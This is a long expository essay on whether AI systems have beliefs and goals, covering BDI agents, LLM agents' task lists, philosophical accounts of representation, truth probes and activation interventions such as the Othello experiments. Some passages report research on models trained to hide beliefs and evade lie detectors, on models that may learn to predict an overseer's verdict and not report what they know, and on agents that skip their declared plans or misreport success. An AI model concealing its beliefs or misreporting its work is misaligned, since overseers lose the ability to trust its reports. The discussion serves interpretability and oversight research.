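Plans are harder to classify. Rao and Georgeff call them a special form of belief about how to achieve things. The plan "Order" is based on the assumption that sending an order gets the goods bought, but nothing in the agent changes the plan if shops stop accepting orders. The programmer presumably included it because ordering normally works, so the plan's presence covaries at most loosely with whether ordering works. I would be wary of calling the plan a belief of the agent without evidence that the agent revises its plans when they fail.

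Sartor also uses "wanted" in a stronger sense, which requires more than the presence of an instruction. In this sense, a system wanted to do something if the action resulted from a process that served its goals in light of its beliefs. The agent's order meets this standard. Anyone with a log of the agent's stored beliefs and goals can trace the order to the goal of buying a laptop and the belief about Shop B's price.

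### When the labels mislead

The trace is easy to read partly because its columns have helpful names. McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, warned AI researchers about such names. In a passage reproduced in *wishful mnemonics* (2023), he wrote that a researcher who calls part of a program "UNDERSTAND" or "GOAL" is "merely begging the question" until he shows that it deserves the name. McDermott suggested that the researcher instead call it something like "G0034" and see whether he could still convince anyone of what it did. Such naming was one of three bad habits that McDermott ridiculed in the paper and, as Ireson-Paine notes in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, admitted to having himself.

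Suppose another shopping program stores "laptop under €900" in a variable named GOAL. One routine sets the variable when the user types a request, and another displays it. A third orders whatever is on special offer and never reads the variable. An investigator who renamed the variable G0034 would find nothing connecting it to any purchase. The variable might count as a belief about what the user asked for, since the program uses it to display the request, but it is not a goal.

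If she renames the BDI agent's goal entry G0034, she can still identify it as a goal, because Sartor's conditions don't depend on the state's name. She can still observe that the agent selects "Buy" because of G0034 and deletes G0034 after the confirmation.

A program can also have goals without a data structure labelled as goals. Rao (1996) observed that working BDI systems have tended to treat beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures, which is convenient for an investigator. But Rao and Georgeff point out that a designer can specify a system in these terms without giving it matching data structures, and that a program could work out its objectives each time instead of storing them. Finding no stored goals is therefore weak evidence that a program has none.

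Even when an entry is well named, we can conclude less from it than the everyday word suggests. Bridewell notes that when we know a person's plans, we can predict which objects and events will matter to her, but that this may not hold for a BDI agent. A person about to order from Shop B would pay attention to a news report that the shop was going bankrupt. The agent in the example has no plan that responds to news, so it would order anyway.

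Entries can also be out of date. If Shop B raises its price to €929 at 10:05 and the agent orders at 10:10 using a price from 10:00, the agent has a false belief about the current price. This is ordinary misrepresentation if the agent normally refreshes its prices. If it recorded them a year ago and never checked again, the entry has probably stopped covarying with the current price and is only a record of an old one. Some BDI languages help with this problem; De Silva and colleagues mention that Jason can store the source of a belief and when the agent formed it.

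A goal can also be out of date because the user's wishes have changed. If the user cancels the purchase in an email that the agent never reads, the agent still has the goal of buying the laptop, although the user no longer wants it. An investigator who reads the goal entry as evidence of the user's wishes would wrongly conclude that the user still wants the laptop.

Finally, the program may act without using its stored beliefs and goals. A programmer might add a shortcut that orders any laptop with a "deal of the day" banner. The belief base and the goals would look the same as before, but a purchase made through the shortcut would not depend on either. To rule this out, the investigator has to find the code that writes and reads each entry and check that the purchase went through it. She can also change "€879" to "€929" in a copy of the program and see whether it still orders the laptop.

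### Task lists and notes in language-model agents

Many language-model agents also keep their plans, task lists and notes as ordinary text. A file might contain the unticked item "Buy a laptop for under €900", with "Shop B: €879" in the notes below it. These entries resemble the BDI agent's goal and belief, but that agent's program uses fixed rules to choose actions based on its stored beliefs and goals. A language model receives the entries as part of a longer text, and nothing guarantees that it will act on them.

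*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents keep to their own plans. A model wrote a plan for a task and then worked through the task one step at a time, with the plan included in its text. An automatic check counted the plan as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the right order, even if it took extra actions in between. On three of the four sets of tasks, agents kept their plans in 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. (The abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out the lowest result.) Agents kept longer plans less often. On one set of web-browsing tasks, DeepSeek-V4 kept 73% of its shortest plans but 6% of those with more than ten steps.

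These figures don't show that the agents ignored their plans. An agent that follows seven of eight steps fails the check, and departing from a plan is sometimes sensible. A perfect score wouldn't show that the plan guided the agent either, because a model might take the same steps without it. To tell whether the plan guided the agent, we need to know what happens when the plan's text is different or absent.

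Liu, Dehghan and colleagues made that comparison in *From Plan to Action* (2026), using 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model repair software. The standard instructions tell the model to find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, fix the bug and check the fix. Without this plan, agents used routines from their training that partly overlapped with it, and they repaired fewer bugs. Removing one step from the plan lowered success even when the agent usually skipped that step. So the plan affected the agents even where they didn't follow it, an effect that counting completed steps would miss. Repeating the plan every five steps reduced violations.

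Liu and colleagues call such a plan "only advisory" because nothing in the software enforces it. Neither team tested the strongest models of 2026, which may follow plans more closely, but the software still wouldn't force them to.

Some developers build the enforcement into the program around the model. *openJiuwen* (Huawei's openJiuwen Team, 2026) describes a coding agent with a "Goal Mode" that stores the task goal outside the model. After each attempt, an evaluator returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked". The program starts another attempt only if the answer is "continue" and the agent hasn't reached a limit on attempts, time or resources. The stored goal keeps the system working but no longer does so once the evaluator judges the task complete. This makes it a good candidate for a goal by Sartor's test, though it belongs to the model and the surrounding program together. Because the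 evaluator can rely on the model's own report of success, the program may stop before the task is finished.

An investigator can't rely on the files alone. For example, to save space, openJiuwen may summarise stored information, replace it with a short reference or leave it out of the text it gives the model. If the note about Shop B's price was in a file but not in the text the model had when it placed the order, the note can't have guided that decision. The investigator needs the exact text the model received at that step.

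Suppose that text contained the user's original instruction, the task list, the note and a copy of Shop B's page. She can edit them one at a time and rerun the step several times after each edit, since the output can vary. If she changes the note to €929 and the agent still orders, it may be relying on the shop's page, in which case the note was only a record. If she changes "laptop" to "tablet" in the task list but not in the instruction, and the agent orders a tablet, it is using the list. If it still orders a laptop, the list probably just repeats a goal that the agent takes from the instruction.

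Edits of this kind show which text the model depends on, but not how it uses that text. The same sentence can serve as an order, a quotation or a reminder of something already done. To tell which, she would have to examine the activations and intervene on them.

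## Testing whether an internal state represents a situation

Smoke covaries with fire, but it isn't a belief that there is a fire. Sartor's second condition excludes it because smoke isn't a state of any system that reacts to the fire. The condition doesn't solve a harder problem, which is that any internal state covaries with many situations at once. An investigator can't say whether the state is false until she knows which of those situations it represents.

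The buyer's name field on the online shop's website usually matches the person ordering, but it always matches what the customer typed. If a state represented the situation it matched best, the field would represent only what the customer typed. An impostor's entry would then be true, and the shop's lawyer could not argue that the shop had a false belief about who was ordering.

### How a state can be wrong

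The philosopher Fred Dretske started from a very strict notion of covariance in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). On his definition, a signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true, given the signal, is 1. Information in this sense can't be false, but beliefs can, so Dretske had to explain how a state that starts out carrying information can later be wrong.

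His first answer relied on a learning period. A child sees horses while an adult corrects her mistakes, until a certain internal state occurs in her only when a horse is there. This learning gives the state the content "horse". If the state later occurs when she sees a cow on a dark night, she falsely believes that the cow is a horse.

Fodor objected that if a cow had come along in the dark during the learning period, it would have produced the same state. So even then the state carried only the information that there was a horse or a cow in the dark, which makes the child's later belief true. This is called the disjunction problem, because we can make any apparent error disappear by adding its cause to the content with an "or".

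Sartor's looser covariance, which is only a tendency, allows for error but doesn't solve this problem, because the child's state might match "horse" 95% of the time and "horse or cow in the dark" every time. Something other than how well the state matches has to make "horse" the right content.

### The answer from function

Dretske later used a state's function to explain how the state can be wrong, as did the philosopher Ruth Millikan. A fuel gauge stuck at half covaries with nothing, but it is still wrong when the tank is empty, because its function is to indicate the fuel level. Similarly, the programmer created the buyer's field so that the shop would know whom it was dealing with, so the name in it is false if the buyer is an impostor. Williams and colleagues define a representation as an internal component whose function is to carry information about something outside the system and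 so drive appropriate behaviour.

Functions don't always come from designers. Dretske discussed bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, magnetic north points partly downward, so bacteria that follow their magnets swim away from the surface, where the oxygen would kill them. If someone holds a bar magnet above the water, the bacteria swim up and die. It seems natural to say that the magnets misled them, but one could also say that the magnets correctly indicated the local magnetic field, which wasn't a guide to safe water in this case.

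Millikan chose between these descriptions by asking what conditions had to hold for the state's users to benefit from it in the past. Swimming along the magnetic field helped earlier bacteria because it led them to safe water with less oxygen. The state therefore represents the direction of safe water, and it is false when the bar magnet points the bacteria elsewhere. On her account, a state can even be wrong most of the time. A beaver slaps its tail to signal danger, and the signal is useful if the danger is real often enough, even if most slaps are false alarms.

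Dretske gave learning a similar role in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). When an animal learns to act on an internal state because that state indicates something, the state acquires the function of indicating it. This version is the closest to what happens in a neural network.

### Whether training gives a network's states a function

On Dretske's reasoning, a pattern of activations has the function of indicating a situation if training led the network to produce that pattern because tracking the situation reduced errors. In the shop's language model, the pattern for today's customer inherits this function from the network's general way of forming such patterns, even though nobody trained the model on that customer. In the same way, this morning's reading on a fuel gauge can be wrong even though nobody designed that particular reading.

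A language model trained to predict text could have internal states whose function is to track what is true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) defend this possibility in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* against the objection that the states of such a model can only have the function of predicting text. They reply that the objection confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, yet humans track the truth about many things, partly because doing so helped them reproduce. Tracking the truth could likewise help a model predict text. Experiments are needed to show that a particular model has states with this function.

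Ambiguity in the training data is a more serious difficulty, because it brings back Fodor's objection. Suppose developers trained the shop's model on old fraud cases in which all the impostors ordered at night. A state that tracked night orders would have reduced errors just as much as one that tracked impostors. Then a genuine customer orders at 2 a.m., and the state occurs. Millikan would say that the state was useful in training only because the night orders came from impostors, so it represents the customer as an impostor and is false. A follower of Dretske could say that the state acquired its function by indicating night orders, so it represents the order as a night order and is true.

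An investigator can't settle that dispute by experiment, but she can find out which property the state follows when one is present without the other. If the state follows impostors by day as well as by night, the dispute no longer matters to her case.

### Building and checking a probe

The researcher begins by collecting contrasting cases, which should differ in the property she cares about and as little else as possible. Pairs work well. For example, she can write the same order twice, once with a customer who gives her own name and once with a customer who gives her neighbour's. In real fraud files, the impostors might also write shorter messages or buy more gift cards, and the probe could learn those differences instead.

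She then chooses a layer and a token at which to record the activations. In most language models, information moves from earlier tokens to later ones, so researchers often use the last token of the relevant passage. She should choose the layer using conversations that are not in the final test, because a model may have dozens of layers and the best of them can score well by luck.

Next she trains the probe. If a layer has 4,096 activations per token and she has 2,000 conversations, a linear probe (*w*·*h* + *b*) can almost always classify every training example correctly, even if she assigns the labels by coin toss. A perfect score on the training examples therefore doesn't show that the layer represents the situation, so she has to test the probe on conversations she didn't use for training.

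She should also test the probe on new kinds of conversation. If she trained it on laptop orders in English, she can try gift card orders, or orders in Spanish. A probe that passes on new laptop orders but fails on gift cards has probably learned something specific to laptop fraud.

The remaining checks concern what the probe itself has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict it, which a probe could do only by memorising the labels. They proposed judging a probe by how much better it does on the real task than on the arbitrary one. An investigator can also train a classifier on the words of the conversation alone. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's result is no reason to think the model has inferred anything about the customer.

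Another risk is that a powerful probe computes something the model did not. Suppose the activations record the name the customer typed and the name on the card, but the model never compares them. A probe that is itself a large network could compare the names and report a mismatch that the model had not detected. A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so it has much less capacity to add computation of its own. This is a good reason to prefer linear probes, although they will miss information that the model stores in a more complicated form.

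### A hundred statements

The hardest part is choosing contrasting cases that rule out other properties the state might represent. Suppose a researcher tests whether a model represents the truth of statements by collecting 50 true ones, such as "Paris is the capital of France", and 50 false ones, such as "Paris is the capital of Peru". People often say the true ones and almost never say the false ones, so an internal state that differs between the two sets might represent how common a statement is rather than whether it is true.

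Suppose the model has just two activations. One, *t*, is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The other, *c*, is 1 for a statement that people commonly make and −1 for one they rarely make. The probe computes *w*₁*t* + *w*₂*c* and classifies a statement as true if the total is above zero. In all 100 statements *t* equals *c*, so the total is (*w*₁ + *w*₂)*t*. Any coefficients with a positive sum classify every statement correctly, so the training data don't favor *t* over *c*.

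The researcher then collects another 100 statements. Half are true but rarely said, such as "Ouagadougou lies north of Accra", and half are false but commonly said, such as "Lightning never strikes the same place twice". For these statements, *c* is always the opposite of *t*, so the total is (*w*₁ − *w*₂)*t*.

| Coefficients (*w*₁, *w*₂) | What the probe reads | Correct in the first set | Correct in the second set |
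| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | Truth | 100 | 100 |
| (0, 1) | Whether people commonly say it | 100 | 0 |
| (½, ½) | An equal mixture | 100 | No verdict: every total is zero |

A probe that fails on the second set is a poor measure of truth, but the model may still represent truth. In this example, one of the model's activations tracks truth, and two of the three probes missed it. The researcher can train a new probe on all 200 statements, which it will sort correctly only if it gives *t* more weight than *c*. If no linear probe could sort them, she would have some evidence that the layer doesn't represent truth in a form that a linear probe can detect.

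Success on both sets rules out "commonly said" as what the internal state represents, but the state could still represent something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein mention being true and easy to verify online, being true and believed by most Westerners, and being accepted by the scientific community. These are hard to separate from truth because researchers need statements whose truth they are sure of, and those tend to be statements that people can verify and scientists accept.

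### Truth probes since 2023

This problem affected the best-known early truth probes. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained theirs on statements with true and false labels. Collin Burns and colleagues did without labels and used consistency instead. Their probe gives a probability *q* to a claim and *q*′ to its negation. As *How to quantify the coherence of a set of beliefs* (2024) sets out, training then makes this quantity as small as possible:

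(*q* + *q*′ − 1)² + min(*q*, *q*′)²

The left-hand term penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1, and the right-hand term penalises indecision. If the probe assigns *q* = 0.9 to the claim and *q*′ = 0.1 to its negation, the total is 0.01. With 0.5 for each it is 0.25, and with 0.9 and 0.8 it is 1.13. But a probe for "most Westerners believe this" can score just as well, because most Westerners who believe a claim don't also believe its negation.

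In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested both methods and found that they failed to generalise in basic ways. Azaria and Mitchell's datasets contained sentences like "Penguins can fly" but none like "Penguins cannot fly". On a dataset of common facts, adding negated sentences reduced the probes' accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, depending on the layer and the training method. This happened even when the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. Burns's method also gave unreliable results when sentences were rephrased using negations.

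Lennart Bürger, Fred Hamprecht and Boaz Nadler explained the failure in *Truth is Universal* (2024). They found one direction in the activations that separates true from false statements generally, and another that separates them in opposite ways for affirmative and negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can't distinguish these directions, for the same reason the probe in the example couldn't distinguish *t* from *c*.

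Later probes did better on simple statements. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that classified unambiguous statements as true or false with 94% accuracy from the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B. In later layers, the information was either gone or no longer linearly readable. So when a model gives a wrong answer, its earlier layers may still have distinguished the true answer from the false one.

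A model's beliefs are much harder to detect when it has been trained to hide them. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, including two activation probes. On 31 models prompted to lie, ranging from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. Cooney then tested the detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he confirmed by reading the models' written reasoning. Both activation probes did sharply worse. A detector that read the written reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 (guessing would give 0.5), but it had an advantage because Cooney had included only beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. He concluded that current lie detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

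### Four standards for a belief

Each early probe relied on one sign of belief, either accuracy or consistency. Herrmann and Levinstein propose that a representation should meet four standards together: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree. Use, the subject of the next section, requires that the representation help determine the model's output.

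*Accuracy* means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on questions where the model ought to be right. The requirement applies even when we are looking for false beliefs. When we learn to understand a foreign speaker, we first assume that she is right about obvious things, such as whether it is raining, and only later discover that she is wrong about monetary policy. The shop's investigator should similarly test her probe on orders where the customer's identity was obvious from the conversation before applying it to the disputed order.

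Herrmann and Levinstein accept in principle that a belief only has to be reasonable given the evidence, which for a model may include misleading text. But they think reasonableness is too hard to test, since we rarely know which falsehoods a model ought to believe after training on most of the internet. Requiring accuracy also limits what researchers can learn directly. For example, they can't check a probe's accuracy on whether humans have free will, because nobody can supply the correct label.

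*Coherence* requires the decoded beliefs to be roughly consistent, to survive rephrasing, and to extend to combinations of statements. A probe that works on "Paris is in France" and on "Proust was a French author" should also work on the two joined by "and". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which statements are true. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a probe that rates both "even" and "odd" as very likely isn't decoding a coherent belief. Coherence also helps distinguish belief from some other properties a probe might track. "Absence makes the heart grow fonder" and "Out of sight, out of mind" conflict, but both are commonly said, so a probe that tracked what people commonly say would rate both as true.

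*Uniformity* requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If the direction a probe uses to identify true statements about city locations is reversed for comparisons of numbers, the model fails this standard, even though a separate probe for each subject would work perfectly.

These standards are specific to belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (Zare, 2026) applied them to representations of emotion in language models and found no direct equivalent of accuracy, because an emotion isn't true or false. Goals aren't true or false either, so an investigator can't test a goal by checking how often it is correct.

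Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, used linear probes with controls to test models against all four standards. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately well on coherence. Uniformity depended on how the probe was trained. Training on varied data produced directions that worked across subjects, so a probe that fails outside the subject it was trained on may show only that its training examples were too narrow.

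### How coherent the beliefs are

In *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) measured coherence in 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They trained probes to sort statements about cities, medicines and word meanings into "true", "false" and "neither". The "neither" statements used invented names, such as a city called Norminsk. The probes also gave each answer a probability, and the researchers checked whether the probabilities for pairs of statements were consistent with each other.

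One rule in the logic they adopted is that a sentence of the form "Given *x*, *P*" can't be more probable than *P*. Suppose a probe gives 0.80 to "Oslo is in Norway" but 0.83 to "Given that Paris is in France, Oslo is in Norway". This pair breaks the rule slightly. At most 0.21% of pairs satisfied all the rules exactly, but making a pair coherent typically took only a small adjustment, about 0.015 per probability for cities, 0.052 for medicines and 0.062 for word meanings. Herrmann and Levinstein don't demand perfect coherence from models or people, so results like these are moderate evidence of belief.

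A model should also update its beliefs coherently, following Bayes' theorem, when it gets new evidence. Suppose a model gives odds of 1 to 2 that a reader's favourite author is Jane Austen rather than Shakespeare, and the reader then says they prefer social observers. If the model treats that remark as four times as likely from an Austen fan as from a Shakespeare fan, its odds should quadruple to 2 to 1.

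Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, made 6,460 comparisons of this kind for each model. They tested five families of models trained only to predict text, with up to about 15 billion parameters. The models' changes correlated with those Bayes' theorem required at about 0.48 for the weakest model reported and 0.74 for the strongest, and the correlation generally rose with model size. But every model changed its odds too little on average. With Llama 3.1 8B's average response, the Austen odds would rise by a factor of about 1.9 instead of 4, leaving them roughly even. The same model changed its odds in the right direction in only 75% of cases.

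The study by Imran and colleagues is limited as evidence about internal states because it used the probability of the words as a substitute for the model's confidence in the claim. They say it is unclear whether this probability captures the beliefs that guide action. A model can assign a high probability to "Shakespeare" as the next word simply because people write about him a lot.

### How stable they are

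Two beliefs can be equally strong and still differ in how easily other information weakens them. Dies and colleagues measured this by pairing each believed statement with the other statements that the probe classified as "true" or "neither". A belief's stability is the share of those statements that leave its probability above a threshold. They set the threshold at the lowest probability of any statement that the probe classified as believed. If a belief stays above the threshold in 176 of 200 pairings, its stability is 0.88.

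The typical average score was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medicines and 0.74 for word meanings. The strength of a belief explained less than half of the variation in its stability. These numbers depend on the method. The scores moved much closer to 1 when the probabilities were estimated another way, so 0.88 is not a fixed property of a model.

Dies and colleagues then checked whether stability predicts behaviour. They matched beliefs of similar strength and had a simulated user challenge each of them three times. The less stable beliefs changed more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. In 24 of the 36, though, the 95% confidence interval included zero. The evidence for most individual combinations was therefore weak, and I trust the overall direction more than any single result.

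Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, found much larger changes in models' answers. They chose 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. After they added misleading context, such as other speakers agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%. Accuracy fell less for facts when the model also answered related questions correctly. In one series of tests, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6% for the facts whose related questions it answered most reliably and by 28.8% for those whose related questions it answered least reliably.

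Xu and colleagues measured only the model's answers, so their results don't show whether it changed its beliefs or just went along with the other speakers. A probe could help distinguish the two if it had passed tests on conversations with similar social pressure. The results also mean the shop's investigator should record activations from the actual conversation, at the point where the model accepted the order, because the model might form a different belief about the customer if asked later in a fresh conversation.

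### Training a model to report what it believes

It would be easier if developers could train a model to report its beliefs honestly and then just ask it. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called the problem of getting a model to do this "eliciting latent knowledge". The knowledge is latent in that it concerns things the people asking can't observe themselves.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, argue that feedback on a model's answers can't guarantee that it will report what it knows. In one of their examples, developers train a model to say whether code is correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. The model could learn to report whether the code is correct or to predict the engineer's verdict. As long as the engineer makes no mistakes, both strategies produce the same answers and earn the same reward. They give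 different answers only later, on code with errors too subtle for her to notice.

Two proven results apply to this situation. Both concern "fully capable" models, which choose the best policy, as measured by the training reward, under every change in circumstances. No real system does this. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable model ends up predicting her verdicts. If she makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce one that predicts her verdicts, provided the training method doesn't favour one fully capable model over another.

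The title is stronger than the second result, which rules out only certainty. The proof doesn't establish how likely the bad outcome is, and real training methods may well favour one kind of model, whether good or bad. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the model and its developers divide the world into the same variables, and that feedback depends only on behaviour. They leave open whether developers could do better by basing feedback on a model's internal states.

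Probes trained on human labels have a similar ambiguity, although the theorems aren't about probes. If the shop's fraud team labelled the investigator's training examples, her probe may have learned to detect whether the team would call a customer an impostor, rather than whether the customer is one. She can test this on orders that the team approved but that the real cardholders reported as fraud a month later. If the probe marks those customers as impostors at about the same rate as the ones the team caught, it is detecting something closer to whether a customer is an impostor than to the team's opinion.

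## Testing whether the state guides what the system does

A probe can find information in a network that the network doesn't use. Suppose one layer of the shop's model has two activations, *a* and *b*, and each is 1 for an impostor and 0 for a genuine customer. The next layer has a unit that makes the model ask for proof of identity, and this unit multiplies *a* by 2 and *b* by 0. A probe that reads *b* will identify every impostor, but changing *b* won't affect the request. If no other unit uses *b* either, then *b* covaries with the situation without guiding any response to it, so it meets Sartor's first condition for belief but not his second.

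A real network can carry a lot of information it doesn't use, because training changes the weights only to reduce errors, and unused information often causes none. For example, a model that reads "good evening" at the start of an order may carry the time of day through all its layers without using it.

### The soprano and the glass

A state can also affect behaviour regardless of what it represents. In *Explaining Behavior*, Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings mean something, but the glass would still break if they meant something else or nothing at all. Beliefs might likewise cause behaviour through their physical properties, while their content makes no difference. *It Is What You Think* quotes Dretske describing this worry again in 1990: the fact that events mean what they do "won't help explain why they do what they do".

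*Dretske on how reasons explain behavior* (2010) outlines Dretske's view that reasons explain behaviour by causing it, and that a belief must cause behaviour because of what it indicates. He distinguished what triggers a piece of behaviour from what connected the trigger to the behaviour in the first place. In a thermostat, a metal strip bends as the room cools, and the bending switches on the heating. An engineer connected the strip to the heating because its bending indicates a cold room. In animals, learning can make this kind of connection for the same kind of reason, so what a state indicates helps explain the behaviour it now causes.

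*Content, intention, and explanation* objects that even if this works for single pieces of behaviour, it works less well for long sequences whose parts make sense only in light of a goal. This is a bigger problem for attributing goals than for attributing a belief about one customer.

An investigator usually can't reconstruct how training connected a particular state to what a neural network does, but she can check whether the state's effects fit its content. Almost any large enough change to the activations will alter what a model writes, so an effect alone doesn't show that the content matters. If pushing the model towards "this customer is an impostor" produces gibberish, the state has an effect, but one unrelated to impostors.

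### How to run an intervention

The investigator can test the shop's model in five steps:

1. *Predict the change.* Before touching the model, she writes down what it should do differently if the state represents the customer as an impostor. In this case, it should ask a genuine customer for proof of identity.
2. *Alter the state.* She adds a list of numbers to the activations in the direction her probe found, or copies in activations from a matching conversation with an impostor. The change should stay within the normal range. If the probe's total usually lies between −3 and 3, pushing it to 30 puts the network in a condition that it never encountered in training.
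3. *Compare with a random change of equal size.* She adds random lists of numbers with the same sum of squares as the first one.
4. *Check that unrelated behaviour is unaffected.* The model should still quote the right price and answer in the customer's language.
5. *Check that related behaviour follows.* A model that takes the customer for an impostor should also refuse to read out the account's past orders, for example.

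Suppose the unaltered model asks 4 of 100 genuine customers for proof of identity. After the push it asks 82, and after a random change of the same size it asks 6. The difference between 82 and 6 shows that the direction of the change matters, not just its size. But random changes are a weak comparison, because most of them barely affect anything the network uses. The evidence would be more convincing if the researcher also pushed along a direction that represents something else, such as the customer being rude, since the model might ask for identification whenever a conversation seems unpleasant.

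The last step distinguishes a belief from a simpler state. If the push only makes the system ask for identification, the state may be no more than an instruction to do so. A belief about who is ordering should affect every decision that depends on who is ordering.

### A network that plays Othello

The best-known example of such an intervention uses the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change squares all over the board.

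Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. They gave it only the moves, as a list of squares, without the rules or a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It had not just memorised games, because a version trained without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves still made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time.

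*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses an analogy to explain how to test whether an internal state guides what a system does. Someone overhears an unseen caller naming Othello moves that are nearly always legal, then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the current position. They would naturally conclude that the caller uses the seeds to keep track of the game. They could test that conclusion by moving one seed and listening to the next call.

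Li and colleagues first tested whether probes could read the state of the board from the network's internal activations. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. Probes that were small neural networks got only 1.7% wrong at the best layer, whereas the same kind of probe got at least 25% wrong on an untrained network.

The researchers then chose one square, such as E6, and adjusted the activations at the fourth layer and every later one until the probe classified the disc there as black instead of white. If the network uses this state, it should now predict the moves that would be legal on the altered board.

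They scored the result by comparing the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Suppose the legal moves are B, C and E, but the network's top three are A, B and C. That counts as two errors, because the network includes A and misses E. The score covers all the moves, so it tests both of the last two steps in the procedure, which require the network to change its predictions for moves the disc affects and keep the rest the same.

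| Source | Change to the board | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with the edit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues | One disc, leaving a position that legal play can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | One disc, leaving a position that legal play can't reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues | One disc changes colour | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues | One disc removed | 2.73 | 0.02 |

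The second row is the most impressive because no legal game leads to those positions. The network can't have learned which moves follow them from examples of the same positions, so it must have combined the altered square with what it represented about the rest of the board.

Li and colleagues compared their edits with making no edit, but not with random edits of equal size. This gap is probably small, because a random edit would be very unlikely to produce almost exactly the right set of moves for a different board.

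A more serious doubt is that, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns, the nonlinear probe may have computed the board itself.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) largely removed this doubt by changing the labels the probes were trained to predict. The network predicts a move for whichever player is next, so the relevant distinction is whether a disc belongs to that player or to the opponent. Linear probes trained to label squares "mine", "yours" or "empty" got up to 99.6% of them right.

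Arithmetic shows why the linear probes for black and white had failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player who moves next and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 when black moves next and −1 when white does. The disc is black when *p* × *m* is 1 and white when it is −1. A linear probe can only add weighted activations, so it can't multiply *p* by *m*, even if the network represents both perfectly. The first probes were trained to detect the wrong content. Once Nanda and colleagues probed for whether a disc belonged to the player who moves next, they could change its owner by adding a single list of numbers at each layer. The table gives the results.

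### What later studies changed

Nanda and colleagues also found that the network doesn't rely only on its internal board to find legal moves. From about halfway through a game, it often had all the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the whole board. Most empty squares are legal moves towards the end of a game, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Editing the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors, so the network still used the board at that stage, perhaps alongside a shortcut.

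The 2022 network was tiny by current standards, with about 25 million weights, but the finding doesn't depend on it alone. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game, including versions of LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them learned the layout of the board. Their result is more about whether the models represent the board than whether they use that representation.

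Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained networks on two games at once, with the same board but different rules. A probe direction learned on one game could alter the network's predictions in the other nearly as well as a direction learned on that other game. The network therefore represented the position in a form that worked for both sets of rules, as a belief about the board should. The team also found a state that represented which game was in progress. Changing that state changed the rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both games, while a matched control change did not. Li and colleagues' original experiment lacked this kind of comparison.

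*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) raises doubt about whether these networks represent the whole board. After training a network to predict Othello moves, the researchers trained it further to report the whole board. It often reported only "enough of" the board to work out the legal moves. Such a network may treat two boards as the same if they differ only in a disc that doesn't affect the next move. The result doesn't contradict the probes, because it concerns what a network learns readily from further training, not what its activations contain. But it does limit what an intervention can show. If two boards have the same legal moves, switching the network's representation from one to the other should not change its next move, so the next move can't reveal which board it represents.

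### When changing the state does nothing

An intervention may have no effect even when the network uses the state. Suppose the shop's model instead asks for proof of identity whenever *a* + *b* is at least 1. With an impostor, both are 1. If the investigator sets only one of them to 0, the total is still 1 and the model still asks, even though it uses both activations. It would stop asking if she set both to 0. With a genuine customer, both start at 0, and setting either one to 1 makes the model ask. So she should try adding the state where it is absent as well as removing it where it is present.

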